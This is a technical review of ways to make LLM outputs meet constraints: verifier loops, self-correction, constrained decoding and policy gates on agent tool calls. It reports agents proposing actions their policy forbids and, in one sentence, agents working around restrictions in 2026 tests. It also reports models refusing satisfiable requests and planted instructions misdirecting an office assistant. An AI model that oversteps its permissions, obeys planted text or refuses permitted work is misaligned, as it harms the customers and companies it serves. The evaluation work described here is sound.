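A revision can turn a bad answer into a good one or a good answer into a bad one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe a loop by the rates at which its parts do each of these things. Let *Q* be the share of drafts that meet all their constraints, *α* the chance that a revision repairs a bad draft, and *β* the chance that it spoils a good one. Let *d* be the share of bad drafts that the verifier rejects and *f* the share of good drafts that it rejects by mistake. If the loop revises only what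 the verifier rejects, one round changes *Q* by

$$\Delta Q = (1-Q)\,d\,\alpha \;-\; Q\,f\,\beta$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 600 are good and 400 are bad. A judge rejects 80% of the bad drafts and 25% of the good ones, and revision fixes half of the rejected bad drafts but spoils a fifth of the rejected good ones. The judge then sends back 320 bad drafts, of which 160 become good, and 150 good drafts, of which 30 become bad. Checking and revising therefore raises the number of good drafts by 130, from 600 to 730.

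If the same judge checks a writer that gets 90% right, it sends back 80 bad drafts and 225 good ones. The loop repairs 40 and spoils 45, leaving five fewer good answers than before. The better writer leaves the judge fewer errors to find and more good drafts to reject. In this sense, a verifier has to be more reliable than the writer. If the judge's false alarms fell from 25% to 5%, the loop would gain 31 answers. An exact checker has no false alarms (*f* = 0), so a round of revision cannot reduce the number of good answers.

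LLM judges are often unreliable checkers. In *MCJudgeBench*, even the best of seven judges agreed with the human labels barely more often than a rule of passing everything would have. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested a loop in which six models answered questions about medical images and an ordinary model-based verifier checked their answers. After five rounds, average accuracy had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6%. When the researchers replaced only the verifier with one that accepted fewer wrong answers, final accuracy was higher on all five datasets.

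False acceptances are harmful because they end the loop while the answer is still wrong. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that edit the code behind technical drawings, found that a verifier can be good at scoring but poor at guiding repairs, or the reverse. It recommends testing verifiers inside the loop where they will be used, because a verifier that helps one model can hinder another.

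The share of answers that the verifier accepts is a poor measure of progress. Wu and colleagues show that it can keep rising while the true share of good answers falls. In their equations, this happens only if the verifier's error rates drift over the rounds, for example because the rewrites contain more of what the verifier wrongly accepts. Their remedy is to estimate the chance that the current answer is already good and stop once another revision is more likely to harm it than improve it. In a stress test on school mathematics, where fixed repair did great damage, stopping early scored 60.6 percentage points higher than five compulsory rounds and used 0.72 rounds on average. The estimate must be calibrated on up to 300 labelled examples of answers before and after repair, which is more work than most users of a loop will have done.

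### Self-correction without outside feedback

A model can check its own output without a separate verifier, but DeCRIM's results with Mistral as its own critic were poor, and newer results on tasks with one right answer are mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models answer questions and then reconsider their answers without new information. Always accepting the second answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

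Two of Zhang's results show how much a model's starting accuracy matters. Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B on the reading questions each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The small model started at 17% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The large model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points, though it spoiled only 5.4%. When a loop revises everything, as here, the formula above gives a break-even starting accuracy of *α*/(*α* + *β*), which is 65% for the small model and 87% for the large one. On average, revision helps below that accuracy and hurts above it.

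The wording of the request to reconsider matters too. In a comparison of five wordings on the reading questions, across 11 models, every wording lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it the least, and models gave up more right answers the more forcefully the prompt pushed them to switch.

Self-correction works better when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models on a puzzle where they had to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula came out true. A solution is hard to find but can be checked by simply going through the formula. When five models reconsidered their answers, they removed about two thirds of their errors on average, and none changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that share reached 13.25%.

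Many hard constraints, like this puzzle, are easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a model can search its reply for "unfortunately" more easily than it can write a good reply without the word. Other constraints, especially those that involve counting, are easy for code to check but hard for a language model, as the 75-word limit showed. It therefore makes sense to have the model check some constraints in the loop and leave the counting to software.

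Soft criteria are a harder test. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 demanding problems, including law essays and mathematics. A judge graded each answer against a checklist of about ten questions that the models couldn't see. The models had up to five turns and received either no feedback or the checklist items they had failed. The scores are strict pass rates in percent.

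| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |

Part of this large contrast comes from hiding the checklist. A model can't check criteria it doesn't know, but users normally put their constraints in the prompt. Lee and colleagues also showed two models the full checklist without saying which items the models had failed. Gemini rose from 29.5% to 70.7% on the first revision and to 75.8% by the fifth turn. Most of that gain came from learning the criteria, and three more rounds of checking added only five points. Naming the failed items raised its score almost 19 points further, which is a better estimate of what an outside verifier adds when the model already knows the constraints. Even this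 estimate may be too high, because the judge that named the failures also graded the answers.

More detailed feedback also helps, but only if it is accurate. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told Llama 4 Maverick either only that its answer to a competition mathematics problem was wrong, or also where it had gone wrong. After ten rounds, the model's accuracy was 73.3% with the detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than without the detail, though still short of what the feedback made possible. When Elder and colleagues added explanations to their repair prompt, the gains became slightly smaller. The results probably differ because Jiang's feedback came from a model with access to the correct answers, while Elder's came from a judge that was wrong about a quarter of the time.

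### What a rewrite can break

A model that rewrites a whole answer to fix one fault can spoil parts that were right. In *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, Barbour and Zhan (2026) asked models for short scientific plans with five headings in a fixed order, two to four bullet points in most sections, no repetition and a marker at the end. Each model then criticised its plan and revised it once. They conclude that revision repairs local faults, such as a missing end marker, better than it preserves overall structure.

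Their figures support the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Qwen3 8B, a conventional model that writes one token after another, included all the headings in 56% of its first plans but only 28% of its revisions. Every revised plan from every model had the end marker, because the researchers' software added it wherever it was missing. Most of the local gains disappear when the marker is excluded. The share of plans with the correct number of bullets rose for one of the five models tested, from 8% to 26%, and stayed level or fell for the others. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 50% to 26%. The loop also revised every plan, including those with nothing wrong. Barbour and Zhan suggest revising only when a quick check finds a failure.

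Another protection is to edit only the faulty part. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, found that regenerating an answer often dropped elements that had been correct. Park's loop first checks for general defects, such as meaningless repetition, and regenerates any answer that has them. It then scores each kind of constraint with its own prompt, so that a verdict on format doesn't affect one on content, and gives the model only a short summary of each verdict. The model does all the checking except for length, which external software counts. The model then changes only the passages the feedback concerns.

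The loop's own evaluation scored the final answer higher than the first draft in 11,686 of 30,000 cases, and a language-model judge preferred the revised answers 64% of the time. The paper's main benchmark scores come from models that Park then trained on the revised answers, so they don't measure the effect of the loop alone.

Revising an answer to meet constraints can also make it worse. In DeCRIM's tests on real users' requests, with Mistral's own list and the trained critic, another judge preferred the revised answer in 37% of cases and the original in 22%. On IFEval, whose constraints are artificial, the judge preferred the revision in 17% of cases and the original in 30%. It still preferred the original more often when the critic was near-perfect. Forcing a model to satisfy an odd rule can make the text odder, and a loop that checks only the rule will accept it.

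### Tokens and delay

Every round needs at least one more call to a model, and each call repeats the request and the previous answer. The added computation depends mainly on how often the loop runs. If each failure in the clinical system led to one further call, an answer took about 1.3 calls on the development data and 1.9 on the test data, a modest increase for full compliance with the limit. The same team later tried to fix readability by writing the answer freely, rewriting it in a clinician's style and then shortening it. This lowered the reading level from grade 13.9 to 12.5, but producing an answer took 9.5 times as long.

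A poor critic achieves less and takes longer, because it sends back answers that need no work. Good feedback reduces the number of rounds. On RealInstruct, Mistral took 2.5 hours to generate all its answers without a loop, 6.9 hours with the trained critic and 11.2 hours as its own critic, the version that lowered its score.

Zhang tried predicting from the first answer whether a revision would be worthwhile, which saves computation whenever a revision is skipped. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with no revisions, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the predictor. But with Qwen3-Coder 30B on the causal questions, the predictor never triggered a revision, so the score stayed at 56.1% when revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. For hard constraints, a simpler method is to run the checking program first and call the model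 again only if the program finds a violation.

Delay is harder to avoid than cost. Chat products usually show a reply as the model writes it, but a checking loop has to hold the reply back until it passes. A customer may not mind waiting a few more seconds for an email, but five rounds of revision would be awkward on a phone call. The loop also has to catch a violation before the output takes effect. It can shorten an overlong reply before the customer reads it, but revising the text can't reverse a refund the model has already paid.

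## The case for enforcing constraints outside the model

Supporters of enforcement begin with actions such as issuing a refund, which can't be reversed by revising the model's output afterward. They argue that a rule that must always hold shouldn't depend on whether the model follows instructions, how the prompt is worded or how accurate an LLM judge is. Software can enforce such a rule by limiting which tokens the model can write or by checking each proposed action before it runs.

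### Masking forbidden tokens

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In constrained decoding, software compares those tokens with a formal description of the valid outputs. The description can be a grammar or a schema, which lists the fields that a piece of data must contain and the type of each. Before it picks the next token, the software does the following:

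1. It finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.

Let *π*(*a* | *h*) be the model's probability for token *a* after the text *h*, and let *A*(*h*) be the set of tokens that can still lead to a valid output. The new probability of each token in *A*(*h*) is

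$$q(a \mid h) = \frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\alpha(h)}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{b \in A(h)} \pi(b \mid h)$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues call *α* the feasible mass in *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026). If *α* is close to 1, the model was already likely to write something valid, and the mask changes little. If it is small, the mask removes nearly everything the model was likely to write, and the output comes from the unlikely options that remain.

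Suppose the shop's software accepts only two replies to a refund request, "offer credit" and "pay refund", and "offer credit" is correct. The table gives invented probabilities for the next token. The last two columns assume the model has already written a draft explaining its decision.

| Next token | No mask | Mask | Draft, no mask | Draft and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Since" | 90% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
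| "pay" | 6% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| "offer" | 4% | 40% | 90% | 98% |

Without a mask or a draft, the model usually begins with "Since" and explains its decision. If the explanation leads to the correct decision 95% of the time, the model is right about 90% of the time overall, but the shop's software can't parse the reply. The mask makes every output valid by blocking "Since", but this leaves a feasible mass of only 10%. Within that 10%, the model slightly prefers "pay", so it now makes the wrong decision 60% of the time.

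Masking can also change the odds between valid outputs, because the software checks whether a valid ending exists and ignores how likely the model is to write it. Suppose the model always follows "offer" with "credit" but follows "pay" with "refund" only a tenth of the time. Without the mask, it writes "offer credit" 4% of the time and "pay refund" 0.6% of the time, so the correct reply is almost seven times as common. With the mask, "pay refund" still comes out 60% of the time, because the software blocks every other word after "pay". In general, the mask divides the probability of a valid output *z* by the feasible mass at every step:

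$$q(z) = \frac{\pi(z)}{\prod_t \alpha(h_t)}$$

This multiplies the probability of "pay refund" by 100 and that of "offer credit" by only 10. Best-of-N avoids the distortion because it discards invalid outputs whole, but here it would need about 22 outputs on average to find a valid one.

### Drafting first and constraining afterwards

The feasible mass depends on what the model has already read, so software can raise it before applying the mask. Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, in which the model first answers without a required format. The software then adds this draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under the mask. In the table, the draft raises the feasible mass from 10% to 92%, and the mask then changes very little. In one of the paper's examples, masking alone led to a 46% probability for the wrong answer,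 27, while masking after a draft put almost all the probability on the correct answer, 14.

Constrained decoding needs the model's next-token probabilities, which providers of commercial models often keep private. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this problem. A commercial model writes a "sketch", and a small local model rewrites it using constrained decoding. When GPT-4 diagrammed the grammar of sentences, 50% of its outputs were valid before the rewriting and 100% were valid after. However, the small model sometimes departed from a good sketch and wrote something valid but worse.

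Reddy and colleagues tested their method on six open models and counted an answer only if it was correct and valid. The table gives their results, in percent, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH500). Answers had to be in JSON, a common data format. "Examples" means the prompt described the format and showed three examples, with no mask.

| Model | GSM8K: examples | Mask | Draft, then mask | MATH500: examples | Mask | Draft, then mask |
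|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 15.2 | 39.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.2 | 49.4 | 73.9 | 21.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.8 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.3 | 81.6 | 91.3 | 44.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 80.9 | 83.0 | 24.8 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90.5 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Drafting first beat masking alone for every model. Masking alone was sometimes better than a prompt with examples and sometimes worse, and it made the most difference where the format was hard. On FOLIO, which tests models on translating sentences into formal logic for a theorem prover, prompts with examples scored below 1% for all six models, masking alone scored 15% to 23%, and drafting first scored 18% to 32%.

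Some of the gain probably comes from the draft itself, which lets the model work through a problem, and would appear even if masks caused no distortion. The remedy for developers is the same either way. It requires a second round of generation, though the second model can be small. A 7B model that drafted for a 1.5B model scored about 91% on GSM8K, higher than the 14B model with a mask alone.

Researchers disagree about how much masking reduces accuracy. *The Format Tax* (2026) compared ten models and four formats, and attributes most of the lost accuracy to the prompt's request for a format and only a small part to the mask. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. Asking three models for JSON changed their accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Constrained Decoding*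 (2026), masking consistently beats free generation when the prompt asks for the same format that the mask enforces, because the mask then removes only invalid outputs. That argument is only approximately right, since a mask can still change the odds between valid outputs, as it did with "pay refund". But the change is small if the prompt already has the model writing in the required format.

The damage seems to depend mostly on the model. *The Format Tax* found almost no loss in recent closed models. In the others, separating the reasoning from the formatting recovered most of the loss. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the danger for models under 3 billion parameters as "wrong answer, valid schema". A developer can measure their chosen model's accuracy with and without the mask, and add a draft if the mask lowers it.

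### Checking an action before it runs

A mask guarantees only the form of an output, so a model can still write a correctly formatted request to refund the wrong order. As *Inference for Reasoning Models* notes, a schema determines an output's shape but not its intent. To enforce rules about actions, the software has to compare each proposed action with the facts of the case.

Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has a written policy and a set of tools. The airline's policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The tool that changes flights doesn't check this, so it carries out a forbidden change without an error. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, turned the sentence into a rule for a gate, which works as follows:

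1. The model proposes a call to the flight-changing tool, and the gate intercepts it.
2. The gate takes the reservation number from the call and looks up the cabin class in its store of facts.
3. If the cabin is basic economy, the gate blocks the call and returns an error with the name of the rule and the policy sentence. Otherwise, the call runs.

The store contains only tool results and what the customer has said, not the model's own statements, so the gate still blocks the change if the model misidentifies a booking as business class. Gates can also guard against customers who lie. In one task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with a gate handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without one succeeded at most once in 16.

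In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the gate allows a call only if those rules permit it. The proof does not show that the rules match the policy or that the facts supplied to the gate are correct.

The table gives the main results on τ²-bench. For the violation rate, Yu and colleagues report the share of executed database changes that broke a separate, hand-written set of rules, while Sankar and colleagues report the number of forbidden calls that ran.

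| Source and domain | Model | Violations: no gate | With gate | Task success: no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reason Less, Verify More*, airline | GPT-4o mini | – | – | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
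| Sankar and colleagues, airline, retail and telecom | Five Qwen models | At least 33 calls | 0 calls | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The gate reduces violations by a large amount, but the violation rates without it depend on how researchers count. Yu and colleagues required a new "yes" from the customer before every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, Gemma's violation rate without the gate is 36.8% rather than 66.3% on airline tasks, and 13.6% rather than 30.8% on retail tasks. The gate still reduces these lower rates, to 2.6% and 5.3%.

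Gates only remove options, but they raised task success on the airline tasks because τ²-bench scores the final state of the database, and a forbidden change usually means failure. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong without any error from a tool. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. Neither *Reason Less, Verify More* nor Yu and colleagues found a gain in retail, where the benchmark's tools already reject many forbidden calls.

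Part of the airline gain comes from Llama making fewer changes. With the gate, it made 28 changes in 250 conversations, down from 413, and passed 117 of the conversations. It must therefore have changed nothing in at least 89 of the conversations it passed. Declining is often the right response in these tasks because many of the customers ask for things the policy forbids. An airline whose customers mostly make legitimate requests should expect a smaller benefit.

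Yu and colleagues also tested a language model verifier that read the whole conversation before each change. Task success was about the same as with the gate, but conversations took 74% longer on average. The gate needed about 3 microseconds per decision.

### Permissions as infrastructure

In *Agent harness engineering: Why better models need stronger harnesses*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) write that capabilities move into the model, while infrastructure in the scaffold enforces permissions, policy and sandboxing (confining an agent to an environment with limited access to outside systems).

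This division is reasonable because a scaffold that helps a model plan may become unnecessary once a better model can plan without it, but a permission records what the company is willing to allow, which doesn't change when the model improves. A more capable model can also do more harm if it exceeds its permissions. In several tests in 2026, agents worked around restrictions they had been told about.

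The gate experiments also support this division. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, still proposed calls that the gates blocked in 43 of 250 airline conversations, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. *Reason Less, Verify More* treats this result as suggestive because nobody has repeated the run. Yu and colleagues used the same ten airline rules for Gemma and Llama, so a company could replace its model and keep its rules.

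External enforcement doesn't make the prompt unnecessary. The agents in these experiments also had the policy in their instructions, so the results measure what enforcement adds to those instructions.

### Turning a policy into rules

A gate can enforce only what someone has written as a test on the call and the available facts. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each policy that such a test can cover. Their gate has no control over what the agent tells people, which can itself cause harm. In their customer service and travel tests, attacks on the agent that could do harm through its reply alone succeeded 41.0% of the time without the gate and 30.2% with it.

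Rules can also be missing by accident. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract the rules from the policy, and it found candidate rules in only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 involved two clauses that the extracted rules didn't include. A missing rule produces no error message, so the company may not notice until someone checks the agent's actions against the original policy.

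Other rules were extracted but unworkable. One policy sentence required the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have helped any customer. Simple automatic checks, such as testing whether a rule blocks the only tool that can satisfy it, found structural defects in 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate extraction with all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never have worked.

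Some errors pass all such checks because the rule runs but misstates the policy. A telecom policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The extracted rule blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations through the gate and counting the calls it would have blocked in successful ones. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

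The basic economy rule blocks some changes that the airline's policy allows. Basic economy customers may move to a better cabin if they keep the same flights, but the tool that changes flights also changes cabins, and the rule blocks both. The researchers examined 15 blocked attempts, all of which would have changed only the cabin. At least four were wrongly blocked, while a judge found other grounds for refusing the remaining 11, such as the payment method. The hand-written rules used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it.

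Hand-written rules also need testing. *Reason Less, Verify More* checked the actions blocked by five hand-written gates against the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right only 2 of 42 times. Removing the cancellation gate lowered task success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. A company is therefore better off with a few accurate gates than with one for every sentence in its policy.

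Even a rule without mistakes can be too crude. Yu and colleagues allowed an assistant to write only to people, channels and links that the user had named, so that instructions planted in messages or documents could not misdirect it. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut success on legitimate tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because much of an office assistant's work involves links and names that it finds by reading. In banking, where customers usually name the person they want to pay or have paid them before, a similar rule lowered success on legitimate tasks by 8.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

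### After an action is blocked

Blocking a forbidden action doesn't complete the task. In one airline task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. Sankar and colleagues found that agents using the Qwen models met the missing requirement and then carried out the blocked action in only 5.5% of cases when the gate returned no reason, and 9.1% when it returned the broken rule and a hint. These low rates are partly desirable, since some of the blocked actions should never happen.

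Giving reasons also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, as agents repeated the same mistake less often. Average task success was 72.7% without a gate, 68.9% with a gate that gave no reasons, and 70.9% with one that did, though the difference between the two gates could be chance. A gate that returns only a refusal is therefore less useful than one that also explains it, and the extra sentence adds almost no overhead.

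Software can sometimes find the permitted alternative itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a blocked call and proves that the rules allow the result. It found one for 88 of the 252 blocked calls whose details were at fault, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran it only after the conversations had ended, so its effect on task success is unknown. No such edit could fix another 1,361 blocked calls, which needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or should not have been made at all. Dana's refund is missing an earlier step, so the gate can hold back the $35 but the model still has to offer her the store credit.

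## The case that the model sets the limit

Supporters of the third view argue that the model sets the limit because even a good gate relies on it to take the next step. A scaffold can reword a request, check the reply or ask for another, but every reply still comes from the model. If the model rarely meets eight constraints at once, the scaffold will rarely have a compliant reply to pass on. In their view, a company in that position should look for a more reliable model before it builds a more elaborate scaffold.

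Their best evidence is Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), the benchmark behind Vasileva's results on the order of constraints. She built it to measure how quickly compliance falls as constraints accumulate, then tested whether three common scaffolds slowed the fall.

### How compliance falls

CSE has 36 types of hard constraint, such as an exact number of sentences, a forbidden letter or a ban on repeating words. Software combines 1 to 12 of them into a request and discards combinations that no answer could satisfy. An example with four constraints is a request for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered about 4,500 requests without a scaffold, and programs checked every constraint.

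Averaged over the models, the per-constraint pass rate with *k* constraints was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Vasileva fitted this curve to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve to within 0.2 points on average. The curve gives 41% at eight constraints, where the strict pass rate was 5.7%.

The average hides large differences between models. The table gives six models' per-constraint pass rates (%) and the number of constraints at which each model's strict pass rate first drops below 50%.

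| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Strict rate drops below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4 | 51.2 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 2 |

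Twelve of the 15 models dropped below 50% at three constraints or fewer.

Vasileva concludes that the strict rate rises only when models meet each constraint more reliably. Failures on different constraints in the same reply are nearly independent, so a prompt writer has few troublesome pairs to separate. The models also seem to understand the rules they break. Her programs gave partial credit, such as 0.96 for writing 48 words when the target was 50. On the ban on repeated words, models averaged 79% partial credit but fully complied only 28% of the time. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted them, counted the words and fixed a sentence that was one word too long, but two of the three pairs in its final answer were still off by one word. A clearer prompt would probably not have helped it count.

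Constraint failures are only approximately independent. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in lists of six. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six in 0.858<sup>6</sup> = 40% of replies, but it did so in at least 50%, so the failures must have clustered in some replies. Refusals are a likely cause of clustering in some models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined about half of the satisfiable requests they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the constraints at once.

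Failures on different constraints may also be independent only in text tasks. In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva had models select items from computer-generated scenes, and their failures were strongly correlated (0.89) because a model that misread the scene got most of the constraints wrong. Models that read the scenes accurately performed almost as well with more constraints. This supports her broader argument, since the models' basic skill determined how many constraints they could handle.

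In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) found the same decline when they gave three models up to 20 instructions at once. With one instruction, all three complied about 96% of the time. With 20, the per-constraint rate was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The drop is partly artificial because they kept impossible combinations, and a reply in JSON could not satisfy nine of the other instructions. They also found more interference than Vasileva did. About 12% of the satisfiable pairs succeeded together less often than their separate rates predict, and no reply had both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions". An average correlation near zero can hide a few such pairs, so they are still worth looking for.

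The decline appears in programming too. In *SWE-IF* (2025), most advanced models met every instruction in fewer than half of the tasks that had three or more instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and position. Kutomanov (2026) reports in a literature review, *Instruction Capacity*, that by 80 rules all five models tested broke at least one rule in almost every reply, however the prompt presented the rules.

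### Three attempts to raise the limit

Vasileva tried each of her scaffolds on three models. For planning, the prompt told the model to write a plan before it answered. Because a plan uses tokens, she compared it with a control that had the same output budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may write, but no instruction to plan. With *k* constraints, the per-constraint rate followed 93.0% × 0.948<sup>*k*−1</sup> for the control and 90.2% × 0.952<sup>*k*−1</sup> for planning. At eight constraints, both give 64%. Two of the models always wrote the plan and the other did so 56% of the time, so the models had not just ignored the instruction. Planning may not have helped because such models already reason before they answer.

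The larger output budget alone, without a plan, raised the point at which DeepSeek V4 Pro's strict rate drops below 50% from three constraints to five. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth of the 15 models with a budget of 4,096 tokens and second with 16,384. Vasileva used the higher figure for Claude and left the other models at 4,096, so others that reason at length might also have ranked higher with a larger budget. The output budget isn't part of a model's weights, and a company that rents a model can usually change it. Some of what looks like the model's limit in these results is therefore a setting in the scaffold.

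To test self-correction, Vasileva asked each model to check and revise its own reply. The strict pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is rough because a few revised replies failed to generate.

In the best-of-5 test, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote five replies to a request, and the request passed if any reply met all its constraints. This raised the strict rate by 22 to 24 points at the number of constraints where it helped most. Retries and self-correction let models handle one or two more constraints before the strict rate dropped below 50%.

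### Why retries run out

A gain of 22 points is substantial, but it is only about two fifths of the largest gain predicted for five independent replies. The prediction comes from the best-of-N formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that one reply meets all its constraints and (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the chance that *N* independent replies all fail. With *p* at 59%, at least one of five replies should succeed 99% of the time. The predicted gain from five replies peaks at about 53 points, when *p* is about 33% and the success rate should rise to 87%. For Vasileva's three models, the predicted peaks were 51 to 54 points.

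The prediction fails because *p* is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose half the requests are easy and a reply to them passes 98% of the time, while half are hard and a reply passes 20% of the time. The average is still 59%. Five replies now almost always solve an easy request, but they solve a hard one only 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67% of the time, so the overall success rate is 84%. In the extreme case, where a model always passes 59% of requests and always fails the others, retrying gains nothing. In general, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is a convex function of *p*,

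$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big] \;\le\; 1 - \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^N$$

where E is the average over requests. Putting the average pass rate into the formula can therefore only overstate the benefit of retries, unless every request is equally hard.

Vasileva's models tended to fail the same requests repeatedly, even though almost none of their replies to a request were identical. This is compatible with failures on different constraints being nearly independent within a reply. A reply that misses its word count is hardly more likely than another to contain a forbidden letter, but a model that misses the word count once is likely to miss it again on the same request.

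The same problem occurs outside language models. *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* (2026) describes running 100 copies of a search program on RNA design puzzles. The formula fits the easy puzzles well and the hard ones badly, because on hard puzzles the searches get stuck on the same faults. To counter this, the program has the copies share their partial designs, with a rule that keeps them from becoming too similar. A scaffold for text could also make its retries less alike, for instance by including the earlier failures in the prompt. Vasileva's best-of-5 test didn't do this, so the limit she found applies only to plain repetition.

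### Better checkers and easier constraints

The self-correction test has a similar gap, because the models had to find their own mistakes, which earlier experiments had shown they do badly. The clinical system, by contrast, used an exact outside checker and brought every answer within its word limit. CSE already has a checking program for each constraint, so it would be easy to feed the failed checks back to the model and have it try again. That would be a much stronger test of the claim that scaffolds achieve little.

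Vasileva also left out enforcement, and she notes that constrained decoding could handle some constraints for the model. Her results suggest this could help a great deal. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints in lists of eight and 90.4% in lists of five. By the product rule, those are strict rates of 17% and 60%. If software could guarantee three of the eight constraints, the strict rate would rise from roughly 17% to roughly 60%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because models already follow some of the easiest rules to enforce, such as a forbidden word, about 90% of the time. A forbidden letter is more promising, because models avoided it only 51% of the time and a mask could block every token that contains it.

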